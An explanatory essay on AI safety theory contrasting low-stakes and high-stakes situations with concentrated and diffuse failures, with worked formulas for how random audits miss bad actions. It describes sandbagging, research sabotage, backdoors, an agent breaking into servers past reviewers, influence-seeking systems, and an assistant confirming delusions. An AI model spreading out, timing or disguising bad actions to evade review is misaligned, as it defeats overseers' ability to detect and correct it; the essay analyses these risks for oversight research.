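# Concentrated and diffuse AI failures, and how they relate to high-stakes and low-stakes risk

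## The original distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes situations

In AI safety research, a concentrated failure is one where an AI system does its damage in a few decisive actions, while in a diffuse failure the damage builds up over many mild actions. Both terms date from 2023 and grew partly out of an older pair, low-stakes and high-stakes situations, which Paul Christiano set out in 2021. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them. An action, which Christiano calls a "decision", is any single output or step that someone could judge good or bad, such as an answer, a code change or a command.

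Suppose an assistant that gives savings advice slightly favors funds that charge too much. Each answer costs the person who asked about a dollar, which nobody would notice or mind much. Over a million answers, the losses add up to a million dollars, but they build up slowly. If the company checks the advice after the first 10,000 answers and corrects the bias, its clients have lost $10,000 and the remaining 990,000 answers are sound. Now suppose an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, manages a museum's digital archive and runs one wrong command that erases the only recording of a language nobody speaks any more. The museum can retrain the agent that afternoon so that it never repeats the mistake, but retraining can't recover the recording.

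The savings assistant is in a low-stakes situation by Christiano's definition. He calls a situation low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much to us, so we care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is high-stakes when a small number of decisions can cause unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) says that low-stakes situations call for good average-case performance, while high-stakes situations require avoiding worst-case failures.

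The low-stakes condition rules out any situation where an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources from people, because a few decisions would then matter a great deal. The condition depends on the situation, so the same model may face low stakes when it suggests recipes and high stakes when it runs a museum's servers, whatever its intentions or abilities. Christiano saw this as an advantage because researchers cannot satisfy the condition by assuming the system will behave well. If a training method itself creates high stakes, assuming low stakes does not remove that problem.

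### The problem Christiano wanted to isolate

Researchers often divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means finding a good objective to train a system on. Inner alignment, or more loosely robustness, means making sure that the trained system reliably pursues that objective, including in situations its training never covered. Christiano was working on outer alignment and found it vague. It was not obvious to him that "find a good objective" was a meaningful goal, and the low-stakes setting gave him a precise substitute. If no handful of decisions matters much, a system can handle an unfamiliar kind of request badly for a while and learn from the results, so nobody has to foresee the tricky cases. This removes most of the worry about robustness, and the main remaining question is whether people can score the system's actions correctly.

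That score is the training signal, the number or feedback used in training to rate a system's action. Online training uses this signal to continue training a system on the actions it takes while in use.

He left the handling of catastrophes for later. He could define the low-stakes half of the problem but could not yet define the catastrophe half precisely, so it seemed natural to start with the low-stakes half. He also expected that work to carry over to catastrophes, since searching for a system's worst behaviour requires some specification of what counts as bad. He thought the low-stakes problem was easier but could still involve harm, because a low-stakes world can deteriorate through small changes that people don't understand.

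Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took up the neglected half in a project that Christiano had proposed. It described two simpler versions of the alignment problem. In the first, the stakes are low but the AI's work is difficult to oversee. In the second, the stakes are high but people can readily assess any particular action. The museum's archive belongs to the second, because anyone can see that erasing the recording was wrong. The case is still hard because careful assessment may be too slow or too expensive to run on every action during use, so the system has to behave well between training updates. An interview with the project's lead researcher, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), calls work on the first "scalable oversight", the study of methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided, and work on the second "catastrophe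 minimization". Redwood's working assumption was that good techniques for each half would combine into good techniques for the whole. This is plausible, though Redwood offered it as a starting point and did not argue for it at length.

### The formula

Christiano also described the low-stakes setting formally. An AI system makes T decisions in sequence. The value of an action at each decision is the total good people can expect if the system takes that action and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.

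The loss per decision, ρ, is an upper bound on how much the values of any two actions can differ at a single step, so it limits how much worse one decision can be than the best one available. With a correction delay of k decisions, developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k. The product ρk is then the most damage the system can do before retraining.

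The target is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved, meaning the gap is at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T, however large T is.

Take ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, and set the fixed multiple at one. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the formula allows a total gap of 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units. Had every decision gone as badly as possible, the loss would have been 10,000 units. Spread over all the decisions, the allowed gap is a tenth of a unit each. In general the gap per decision is ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows:

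| Decisions (T) | √T | Allowed total gap | Gap per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The total gap rises down the table even though the average gap falls. The first row sets no real limit, because a hundred decisions that can each lose at most one unit can never lose more than a hundred units in total. With ρ = 1, the target restricts the total gap only when T exceeds k², which is 100 here.

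In high-stakes situations, where ρ is large, the formula fails to constrain the system. If one decision can do 10,000 units of damage, k stays at 10, and everything people care about in the situation is worth 100,000 units, then ρk is 100,000, and a system could destroy all of it before its first retraining and still meet the target. Christiano made the same point in general terms, saying that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

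The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies decisions made one at a time with feedback along the way. Its central measure is regret, which the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines as the difference between a decision maker's total loss and that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. One of the book's examples is a spam filter that adjusts as senders change their tricks. If regret grows more slowly than T, the filter does as well on average as the best fixed filter chosen after seeing all the mail.

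The simplest method with such a guarantee is online gradient descent, which shifts the decision slightly after each round in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, gives its regret as at most 3GD√T, where D is the width of the set of options and G is the steepest slope the loss can have. The product GD limits the loss from one decision, so it corresponds to ρ, and the constant hidden by the O is 3. With immediate feedback (k = 1), ρ = 1 and 10,000 decisions, regret is at most 300.

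Delay worsens the guarantee, but by less than Christiano's formula allows. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that √T is the best possible rate for general convex costs when feedback is immediate, and that the known guarantee with late feedback is roughly √(T + D), where D is the total delay. For a constant correction delay k, that is about √(kT). In the worked example, this gives 316 units, ignoring constant factors, where Christiano's formula allows 1,000. His target is therefore loose, and theory already does better in the cases it covers.

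### Why a perfect training signal would be enough

Christiano claims that if people could compute the value of every action exactly and use it as the training signal, online training alone would meet the target.

The argument depends on how he defined value. Suppose a system could achieve 100 units by acting perfectly throughout. Its first action is poor, so even perfect behaviour from then on could achieve only 98. Its second action lowers this to 97. Its third and last action is the best available, so the figure stays at 97. The total gap of 3 is the sum of the gaps at each step, 2 + 1 + 0. This holds for any number of steps, because each action is measured against the best value still achievable after the previous one, so each loss is counted once. A perfect training signal measures exactly these gaps and training reduces them, so a regret bound on their sum is a bound on the whole shortfall.

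The same reasoning applies to distributional shift, a change between the inputs a system was trained on and the ones it receives later. The system performs worse until retraining on new data restores its performance. In a low-stakes situation, the total harm from this temporary decline is small.

No training signal is perfect. The best decision may depend on facts that come out years later, so Christiano asked only that the system do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know. In 2025 researchers added another error term to the formula. There is also a deeper difficulty with online training. The system does not have to generalise far beyond its experience, but the signal must score every new kind of action correctly as it appears. If the reviewers of the savings assistant cannot see the slant, they will give slanted answers good scores, and retraining will not remove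 the slant.

### Neural networks and the convexity caveat

The √T guarantee for gradient descent has been proved only for convex losses. A loss is convex when its graph is bowl-shaped, so that following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, is far more irregular. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) states that minimising regret is computationally hard for non-convex losses. The paper recovers the √T rate by assuming that the learner has an "offline optimization oracle", a procedure that can solve the whole optimisation problem on past data at any time. Ordinary training only approximates this procedure.

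Christiano knew this and relied on a heuristic. He argued that the fair comparison is with the best system that training can actually find. Failing to reach the optimum hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, and a satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The argument seems reasonable, but it leaves out a comparison that matters in practice, with whoever would otherwise do the work. A system could come close to the best learnable model and still do worse than the people it replaced.

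He also said that he would change his mind if experiments contradicted the theory, and that those he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with it. Later evidence is more mixed. Researchers have found that neural networks trained on one task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, an effect they call loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that, on four benchmarks, networks kept this ability for much longer when the tasks changed gradually than when they changed suddenly. This is reassuring for a system whose users' requests drift slowly, but less so for one whose owner moves it overnight to a different job. The experiments simulated gradual change by blending or sampling tasks, so they are limited evidence about systems in use.

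### Fast retraining and no irreversible harm

Even with a perfect signal and a well-behaved loss, the argument holds only if retraining is fast and no single decision causes irreparable harm.

Some companies already retrain quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has described training its coding model, Composer, on user interactions and producing a new version every five hours. Because k counts decisions rather than time, it can still be large. Cursor reports that a different model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. A system with that traffic and a five-hour cycle would make about 83 million decisions between updates. If the worst suggestion cost a user one cent, users could lose at most about $830,000 in total before a correction.

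At this scale, the looseness of Christiano's formula starts to matter. Taken literally, ρk√T is uninformative until T exceeds k², which would take about 47,000 years at 400 million decisions a day. The sharper √(kT) becomes informative after the first five hours, and after a year it puts the gap per decision at about 2.4% of ρ. For a system that makes very many small decisions, any mathematical reassurance therefore comes from the theory of delayed feedback, which applies only by analogy because it covers convex losses.

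The other condition concerns irreversible harm, which *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes as "irreparable and lasting damage with no opportunity for subsequent recovery". A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error, which allows an algorithm to try everything once.

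The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the trouble. A learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot know in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the learner can only find out by making an irreversible choice. Some definitions of regret hide this because they compare the learner with a better one placed in the same states. A learner that has landed in Hell scores perfectly from that point on, since every action there is equally bad. Christiano's definition avoids this flaw by counting everything that follows from an action in its value. The value of the wrong choice therefore reflects all the reward it loses, ρ becomes as large as everything at stake, and the formula clearly no longer guarantees anything.

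When harm is irreversible, the goal has to change. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) requires the total expected regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the number of decisions grows. If each unit of regret were an erased archive, a seemingly respectable average gap of a tenth of a unit over 10,000 decisions would mean 1,000 erased archives, and the formula would allow 10,000 by the millionth decision.

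## What makes a failure concentrated or diffuse

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, the main remaining question is whether people can score a system's actions correctly. In practice, they can score only a small share of them. Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger of Redwood Research started from this limit in December 2023, when they classified failures by how they get past human review.

If a software company made people examine every line of code an AI system writes, it would often do better to have them write the code themselves. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a careful review of each one takes ten minutes. Reviewing all of them would keep 208 people busy for eight hours a day, while reviewing a random 2% would take about four people. Greenblatt and Roger's baseline is this kind of random audit, in which reviewers keep examining a small random sample of actions while the system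 is in use and check whether bad actions are more common than expected. A company could avoid even this work by reviewing actions only during training, but it would then not find out if the system behaved differently in use.

Harm can get past random audits in two ways. In an auditing failure, people review a bad action and do not recognise it as bad. In a concentrated failure, the system does irreversible harm in so few actions, or in so short a time, that reviewers have no real chance to step in. Greenblatt and Roger split concentrated failures into two types. In a sampling failure, the bad actions are so rare that the random sample probably contains none of them. In a latency failure, the sample contains some, but the harm is complete before reviewers finish their work.

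Reviewing a 2% sample of actions would not have saved the unique recording that the museum's agent from the previous section erased with one command. There is a 98% chance that nobody reviews the command, and anyone who does will find the recording already gone. The savings assistant's reviewers, by contrast, may read hundreds of slanted answers early enough to act on them and still approve every one.

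Greenblatt and Roger wanted categories that would indicate which technique could have prevented a failure. Some techniques help reviewers judge better, some direct their attention to the most important actions, and some speed up the review.

The opposite of a concentrated failure has gone by several names. Greenblatt, in *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures*, asked what to do when failures "occur diffusely over many actions". Vivek Hebbar (2025), in *Low-stakes Control*, used Christiano's term "low-stakes" for much the same thing and applied it to AI systems that might undermine safety research by adding subtle bugs or withholding their best ideas. His later post, *How can we solve diffuse threats like research sabotage with AI control?*, uses the now common term "diffuse".

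### The chance of noticing

A short formula connects these categories. Let p be the share of actions that people review, and d the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad action when looking at it. Reviewers notice a given bad action only if they both sample it and recognise it, which has probability pd. They miss it with probability 1 − pd. If the system takes n bad actions and the chances are independent, they miss all of them with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of noticing at least one is therefore

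1 − (1 − pd)^n

With 2% of actions under review, it gives these values:

| Bad actions (n) | Reviewers always recognise them (d = 1) | Reviewers recognise a quarter (d = 25%) | Reviewers never recognise them (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 0% |

The top of the table shows sampling failures. Greenblatt and Roger used the example of 20 bad actions, where even perfect reviewers would probably see none of them. The last column shows a purely auditing failure, which more sampling would not change.

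Even when d is very small, reviewers will probably notice a failure eventually if the system gives enough answers. Suppose they recognise only one in 10,000 of the slanted savings answers they check, and they check 2% of all answers. The chance that they have noticed one is 2% after 10,000 slanted answers and 86% after a million, but by then the clients have lost a million dollars.

Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals to test. A European opinion on foot-and-mouth disease from 2021, *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, multiplies the chance that an animal which looks ill really has the virus by the chance that the laboratory test finds it, and puts the product where pd stands above. It then turns the formula round to find the n that gives a chosen chance of detection, S:

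n ≈ ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − pd)

With a 2% sample, reviewers have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad action if there are 149 of them and reviewers recognise every one they see. If they recognise only a quarter, there must be 598. Hebbar said that the "great number" of actions in his definition "might just be like hundreds", which is about how many it takes for a 2% sample to start being dependable.

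The formula is slightly inexact when reviewers draw a fixed number of actions from a limited pool, because each harmless action they draw raises the chance that the next one is bad. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives the exact version and applies it to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If inspectors test 20 animals with a perfect test, their exact chance of finding an infection is 49.2%. The simple formula gives 48.8%, which is close enough for most purposes.

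### What a clean audit shows

If reviewers examine 200 of 10,000 actions and find nothing wrong, the system may still have taken many bad actions. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) makes the same general point about animal disease. Vets would need a perfect test on every animal to be certain that a herd is healthy, so they can only say how confident they are that it is.

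If something does not happen in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. After 200 reviews that find no bad actions, the limit is 1.5%, or 150 bad actions among the 10,000. If reviewers recognise only a quarter of bad actions, the limit rises to 6%, or 600 bad actions. That is a good result for the savings assistant, because 600 slanted answers cost the clients only $600. But even the 1.5% limit is almost no reassurance for an agent that can erase irreplaceable recordings.

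Finding one bad action also justifies different responses in the two settings. One command that erases a unique recording is reason enough to stop the agent. One slanted savings answer may be an ordinary mistake, so reviewers have to estimate how often such answers occur. Suppose 5% of an honest assistant's answers would look slanted by accident, and 10% of the real assistant's answers look slanted. In 200 reviews, the honest assistant would produce about 10 suspicious answers, give or take 3, and the real one about 20, a clear difference. In 20 reviews, the expected numbers are 1 and 2, too close to tell apart. For mild actions, then, the formula gives the chance of finding a first clue, and a firm conclusion takes more reviews.

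### When the chances are not independent

Random sampling makes the draws independent, or nearly so, but nothing similar makes reviewers' mistakes independent. Reviewers who miss one bad action because they lack the necessary knowledge will probably miss the next one of the same kind.

Suppose two companies both find in tests that their reviewers recognise 25% of bad actions. At the first company, reviewers are hurried and have a one-in-four chance of recognising each bad action they check. At the second, they always recognise one of four kinds of bad action and never recognise the other three, and each faulty system commits only one kind. If both companies review a random 2% of actions, the first has a 39% chance of having noticed something after 100 bad actions. The second has a 22% chance, because there is an 87% chance that reviewers check at least one bad action and a one-in-four chance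 that it is the kind they recognise. After 10,000 bad actions, the first company is almost certain to have noticed something, while the second still has only a 25% chance.

An average recognition rate can therefore make a review process look better than it is, and the error grows with n. Diffuse failures have a large n, so the reassuring results in the lower rows of the table depend most on an assumption that may not hold.

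### One failure of both kinds

Greenblatt and Roger gave an example in which the categories overlap. An AI system needs ten bad actions to cause a catastrophe. Reviewers have a 1/5 chance of sampling each action and a 1/4 chance of recognising it as bad if they do. They therefore have a 1/20 chance (pd) of catching any given action, and about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

If the reviewers recognised every bad action they saw, the chance of detecting the problem would rise to 89%. If they instead kept their present skill but looked at all ten actions, it would rise to 94%. Either improvement alone would probably have revealed the problem, so this is both an auditing failure and a sampling failure. Better sampling helps a little more here only because sampling was the weaker factor.

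Because p and d enter the formula only as a product, reviewing twice as many actions has the same effect as recognising failures twice as reliably. Either change would raise the 40% to 65%. Doubling the sample takes twice as many reviewers, but doubling their reliability may take research that nobody has done yet. Sampling is also limited, because a company that reviews 2% of actions can raise pd at most 50-fold, by reviewing everything. If d is zero, pd stays at zero even then.

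### Concentrated relative to a review process

No fixed number of bad actions makes a failure concentrated, because concentration also depends on the share of actions a company reviews. Suppose a failure needs 20 bad actions and reviewers recognise every one they see. A company that samples 2% of actions has a 33% chance of catching at least one, compared with 88% for a company that samples 10% and 99% for one that samples 20%. The failure is concentrated for the first company but hardly so for the third. In his notes on non-concentrated failures, Greenblatt treats the degree of concentration as "a quantitative question".

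Speed works in a similar way. The formula gives the chance that reviewers will ever notice a bad action, and says nothing about when. A simple way to include the delay is to count only those bad actions whose review can finish before the harm is complete. Suppose the harm takes 100 bad actions, a review takes two hours, and reviewers sample 2% of actions and recognise every bad one they see:

| Bad actions per hour | Hours until the harm is complete | Bad actions early enough to count | Chance of noticing in time |
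|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 80% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Every row has the same number of bad actions. At one an hour the failure is diffuse, and at fifty an hour it is a latency failure that a larger sample could not prevent. If reviews took ten minutes instead of two hours, the figure in the last row would be about 84%.

This matters most when a company runs many copies of a system at once. For example, 1,000 copies of an agent that manages hospital appointments might share a fault in how they handle dates, and at midnight each might delete a day of bookings. Reviewers who check a 2% sample would see about 20 of the deletions, so they would almost certainly find the fault, but only some hours after the bookings were gone. A single copy that waited for each review before continuing would have deleted only one day of bookings, but it would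 also have done very little work for the hospital.

A company may also have several reviews of different speed and depth, and the type of failure then depends on which review is considered. For example, a five-minute check might raise a suspicion but leave nobody confident enough to shut the system down, while the two-day investigation that would settle the matter ends too late. This is an auditing failure of the quick check and a latency failure of the investigation.

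When a single action does all the damage, only a review before the system acts could help, because even the fastest review afterward comes too late.

### Three properties behind the two labels

The terms "concentrated" and "diffuse" combine three properties that can vary separately: the number of bad actions needed to cause an unacceptable outcome (Z), how quickly those actions follow one another, and how easily a reviewer can recognise each one as bad (d). In the formula, Z limits how large n can grow before it is too late, and the pace of the actions determines how many of the n actions count.

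Definitions of concentrated and diffuse failures emphasise different features. Researchers at Anthropic define concentrated threats as those involving a small number of actions, and diffuse threats as behaviour that is catastrophic only when an AI repeats it over time, such as sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Their definition covers the number of actions and, loosely, their pace. Hebbar describes diffuse threats as "many small, seemingly innocent actions", which adds that the actions are hard to recognise. His talk contrasts these with earlier experiments in which a single backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets someone into a system later, counted as a catastrophe. Backdoors can look innocent too, so the contrast is between many actions and one, and it would hold even if the small actions were easy to spot.

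Five invented cases show how the properties come apart:

| Failure | Bad actions | Pace | Easy to recognise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent erases the museum's only recording | One | At once | Yes |
| Copies of an agent delete hospital bookings at midnight | A thousand | Within minutes | Yes |
| An assistant slants its savings advice | Many | Over months | No |
| An assistant is rude to customers | Many | Over months | Yes |
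| An agent puts one subtly wrong formula into software for designing bridges | One | At once | No |

The savings assistant's slant and the rude assistant's rudeness are both diffuse failures, but the slant is much harder to detect. Reviewers who read a small sample of answers will soon see the rudeness, and the company can train it away. They won't notice the slant, however many answers they read, until someone works out how to recognize it. Researchers who describe diffuse failures as hard usually mean cases like the savings assistant, where the difficulty is recognizing the failure. The large number of actions helps reviewers, since it gives them more chances to catch it.

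A random sample will probably miss the wrong formula, and a reviewer who does see it may approve it. The agent makes the mistake in an instant, but the harm becomes irreversible only when a bridge built with the software is carrying traffic, so there are years in which someone could find the mistake. The time available for correction runs from the bad action to the irreversible harm, and it can be long even when the action is quick.

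Whether a failure is recognisable also depends on what reviewers look at. Two pieces of code may each be sound but make conflicting assumptions that together open a security hole. A reviewer who reads only one of them will find nothing wrong. If reviewers pick 2% of the pieces at random, their chance of picking both members of a given pair is 2% of 2%, or 1 in 2,500. Sampling 2% of whole projects would raise the chance to 2%, though each review would take longer.

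*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives an example that is even harder to classify. A small hypothetical hacking group faces a target built on unfamiliar software and might well give up. An AI system makes the attack feasible by explaining how the software fits together, interpreting its logs and adapting some existing code, all of which it might properly do for any customer.

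A reviewer who approves each of these answers has arguably made no mistake, because explaining some software is usually a good action when judged by expected value, as Christiano proposed. Saying that d is low here is misleading, since there may be no bad action to recognise on the available evidence. If the reviewer could see the group's purpose, the same answers would count as bad and the formula would apply again. The classification assumes that harm divides into actions that someone with the right information could judge bad. That assumption is reasonable for the savings assistant but weaker where the harm arises from what different people do with a system's help.

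### Abrupt and gradual loss of human control

In 2019, two years before he defined low stakes, Christiano drew a contrast that sounds similar but concerns something else. *What failure looks like* describes two ways humanity might lose control of its future, which he called going out with a whimper and going out with a bang.

In the gradual version, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure over short periods, but helps much less with other goals. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by trial and error, for example, but preventing crime requires understanding what works and why. For a while, people notice when the measure and the goal diverge, and correct the measure. As the world grows more complicated, they hand this correction over to automated systems, which also pursue something measurable. Companies keep making profits and many people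 do get richer, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The abrupt version begins with systems that seek influence. Christiano argued that training might favour such systems because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. He thought it very plausible that they would appear by default, but did not know how often. They would be useful in ordinary times. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack would set off a chain of failures in automated systems that people had come to depend on, and recovery would be impossible.

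A gradual loss of control can lead to a sudden collapse, because it creates the dependence that makes the collapse possible. Christiano also allowed for an ending without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), between decisive and accumulative existential risks. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system whose influence is pervasive and self-reinforcing. An accumulative risk comes from many AI systems that cause smaller disruptions in particular parts of society, which interact until society is so fragile that a further shock brings it down. She compares this to climate change,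 where many minor emissions add up to a large total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after long periods of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses. A cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets already under strain collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario shows that such a path is coherent, but gives little idea of how likely it is. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that an accumulative process is too complex to predict by agreeing that the complexity is real and arguing that it calls for monitoring. She leaves testing the model by simulation to future work.

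These accounts describe how harm builds up in society, whereas "concentrated" and "diffuse" describe how the bad actions of AI systems are distributed relative to the people who review them. An abrupt catastrophe can have a diffuse cause. For example, an AI system might spoil a laboratory's safety research through hundreds of small errors over a year. If the laboratory then relied on that research when it released a far more powerful system, the result could be a sudden collapse.

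Concentrated failures can also contribute to a gradual decline. A series of separate disasters at banks and hospitals, each caused by a few actions, could erode public trust over a decade, even if none came close to being an existential catastrophe.

Gradual loss of control can also happen without any action that a reviewer would mark as bad. In Christiano's version, many systems do exactly what their owners ask, and the problem is what people have chosen to measure. In Kasirzadeh's version, the disruptions come from many systems with different owners, so a company that perfectly reviewed all of its own system's actions would still see only its share of the disruptions.

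The harm also adds up differently. The losses from the savings assistant are a simple sum, and the millionth slanted answer does no more harm than the first. In an accumulative process, disruptions amplify one another, so a mistake that a healthy society would absorb can do enormous damage to a weakened one. In Christiano's terms, the loss per decision, ρ, would rise over time, and decisions that were low-stakes at the start could become high-stakes even if the system making them did not change.

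## How the two distinctions line up

Researchers often treat the two pairs of terms as interchangeable, as Hebbar did with "low-stakes" and "diffuse". Greenblatt and Roger noted that people sometimes call concentrated failures "high-stakes failures". Swapping the terms usually does no harm, because a failure that takes thousands of mild actions tends to happen where single actions matter little. But the two pairs classify different things, and some cases combine the terms in unexpected ways.

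"Low-stakes" describes a situation, and it applies before anything has gone wrong. The savings assistant's job is low-stakes and the museum agent's job is high-stakes, even if neither system ever makes a mistake. Christiano introduced the low-stakes condition as an assumption that makes the alignment problem easier. A researcher can suppose that any small number of decisions matters very little and work on the difficulties that remain, without having to believe that the assumption holds for the most powerful systems.

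"Concentrated" and "diffuse" classify a real or hypothetical failure by the technique that would have prevented it. The terms therefore depend on how a company reviews its system's work, which is not part of Christiano's definition of low stakes.

### From loss per decision to number of bad actions

Christiano's formula doesn't include a count of bad actions, but one is easy to add. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The paper defines Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting. The derivation below, which connects Z with Christiano's ρ and k, comes from neither Christiano nor that paper.

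Let L be the smallest loss that people would find unacceptable. One bad action costs at most ρ, so n bad actions cost at most nρ, and the loss can't reach L until nρ is at least L. The smallest number of bad actions that could do it is therefore

Z = L/ρ

rounded up to a whole number. Before anyone can correct the system, it makes k decisions, which together cost at most ρk. The situation is low-stakes if ρk is much smaller than L. Dividing both sides by ρ gives

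k ≪ L/ρ = Z

In words, a situation is low-stakes when the system can make far fewer than Z decisions before correction.

This version is a little stricter than Christiano's, because L can be much smaller than everything at stake. For example, a museum might find the loss of 1% of its archive unacceptable. This version is also cautious, because ρ is the damage from the worst possible decision. If most bad actions do less damage than that, a failure takes more than L/ρ of them.

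Suppose L = 1,000, ρ = 1 and k = 10. Then Z is 1,000, and the system can lose at most 10 units before the first correction. Even if it behaved as badly as possible throughout, developers could correct it 100 times (Z/k) before the loss reached L, so this is clearly a low-stakes situation. The savings assistant has the same ratio if its company considers a loss of a million dollars unacceptable, since each slanted answer costs a dollar and the company checks after 10,000 answers.

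Now suppose the company runs 200 copies of the first system, and each copy makes ten decisions before a correction reaches it. Together they make 2,000 decisions, twice Z, so they could do unacceptable harm before the first correction. The situation is no longer low-stakes, even though the model is the same and no decision does more harm than before.

| Copies | Decisions before correction (k) | Greatest loss before correction | Rounds of correction before the loss reaches L (Z/k) |
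|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

There is no sharp line between the rows. Whether ten copies count as low-stakes or high-stakes might depend on how often corrections fail. Faster correction can make up for scale, but only to a point. If the company corrected its 200 copies after every decision, k would fall to 200 and the company would have five rounds. With 1,000 copies, one decision from each is enough to reach L.

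These figures assume that every copy acts as badly as possible at the same time. Copies of one model share its faults, so they can fail together, as the hospital agents did when they all deleted bookings at midnight. The low-stakes condition is also supposed to hold whatever the system does, so it can't depend on most of the copies behaving well.

The condition k ≪ Z can fail because Z is small or because k is large. For the museum, L and ρ are both one irreplaceable recording, so Z is 1 and no later correction is fast enough. For the 200 copies, Z is still 1,000, but k now exceeds it. The museum case resembles Greenblatt and Roger's sampling failure, and the case of the 200 copies resembles their latency failure.

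The match is loose, though, because a sampling failure also depends on p, the share of actions that people review. For example, a failure with Z = 20 looks low-stakes at a company that can retrain its system after every decision (k = 1). But if reviewers check 2% of actions, a system that always acts badly will take 50 actions on average before they check one, and the harm is complete after 20. Christiano avoided this problem by assuming that developers train on all the data up to a given point. If they review only a sample, k has to include the wait until a bad action comes up for review, which is about 1/p decisions.

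Including the reviewers' skill in k as well would be a mistake, because a failure that nobody can recognise would then have an infinite correction delay and always count as high-stakes. Christiano defined the low-stakes setting to isolate the question of whether people can score actions correctly, so that setting must allow cases in which they can't.

### Few or many, recognised or not

Sorting failures by the number of bad actions and by whether reviewers recognise them gives four cases:

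| | Reviewers recognise the bad actions they check | Reviewers do not recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| **Few bad actions** | An agent erases the museum's only recording | An agent breaks into its company's servers in a few steps that even the best reviewers would approve |
| **Many bad actions** | An assistant is rude to customers | An assistant slants its savings advice |

Reviewers soon notice the rudeness but not the slant, so only the slant continues. This is why Greenblatt and Roger say that when a company uses random audits, low-stakes failures are always auditing failures. If a system has taken 1,000 bad actions and reviewers check a random 2% of all its actions, the chance that they have checked none of the bad ones is less than one in 500 million. If they still haven't noticed a problem, they have almost certainly looked at bad actions and approved them.

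The argument assumes that a company corrects the failures it notices. But a company might know that its assistant is rude and not fix it because retraining is expensive, or know about the slanted advice and keep it for the profits. These failures persist even when auditing works, so better reviewers would not end them.

High-stakes failures can be concentrated or diffuse. Reviewers check the museum agent's command too late or not at all, whereas in the break-in they could check every step in time and still let it through.

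Real conversations provide an example of many bad actions going unrecognised, at least by the people closest to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem was that Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied invented information. This could happen in as few as 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

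In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe problems of this kind received more approval than average. A company that trained its model on these ratings would probably reinforce the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. Developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to the answers more likely to cause these problems.

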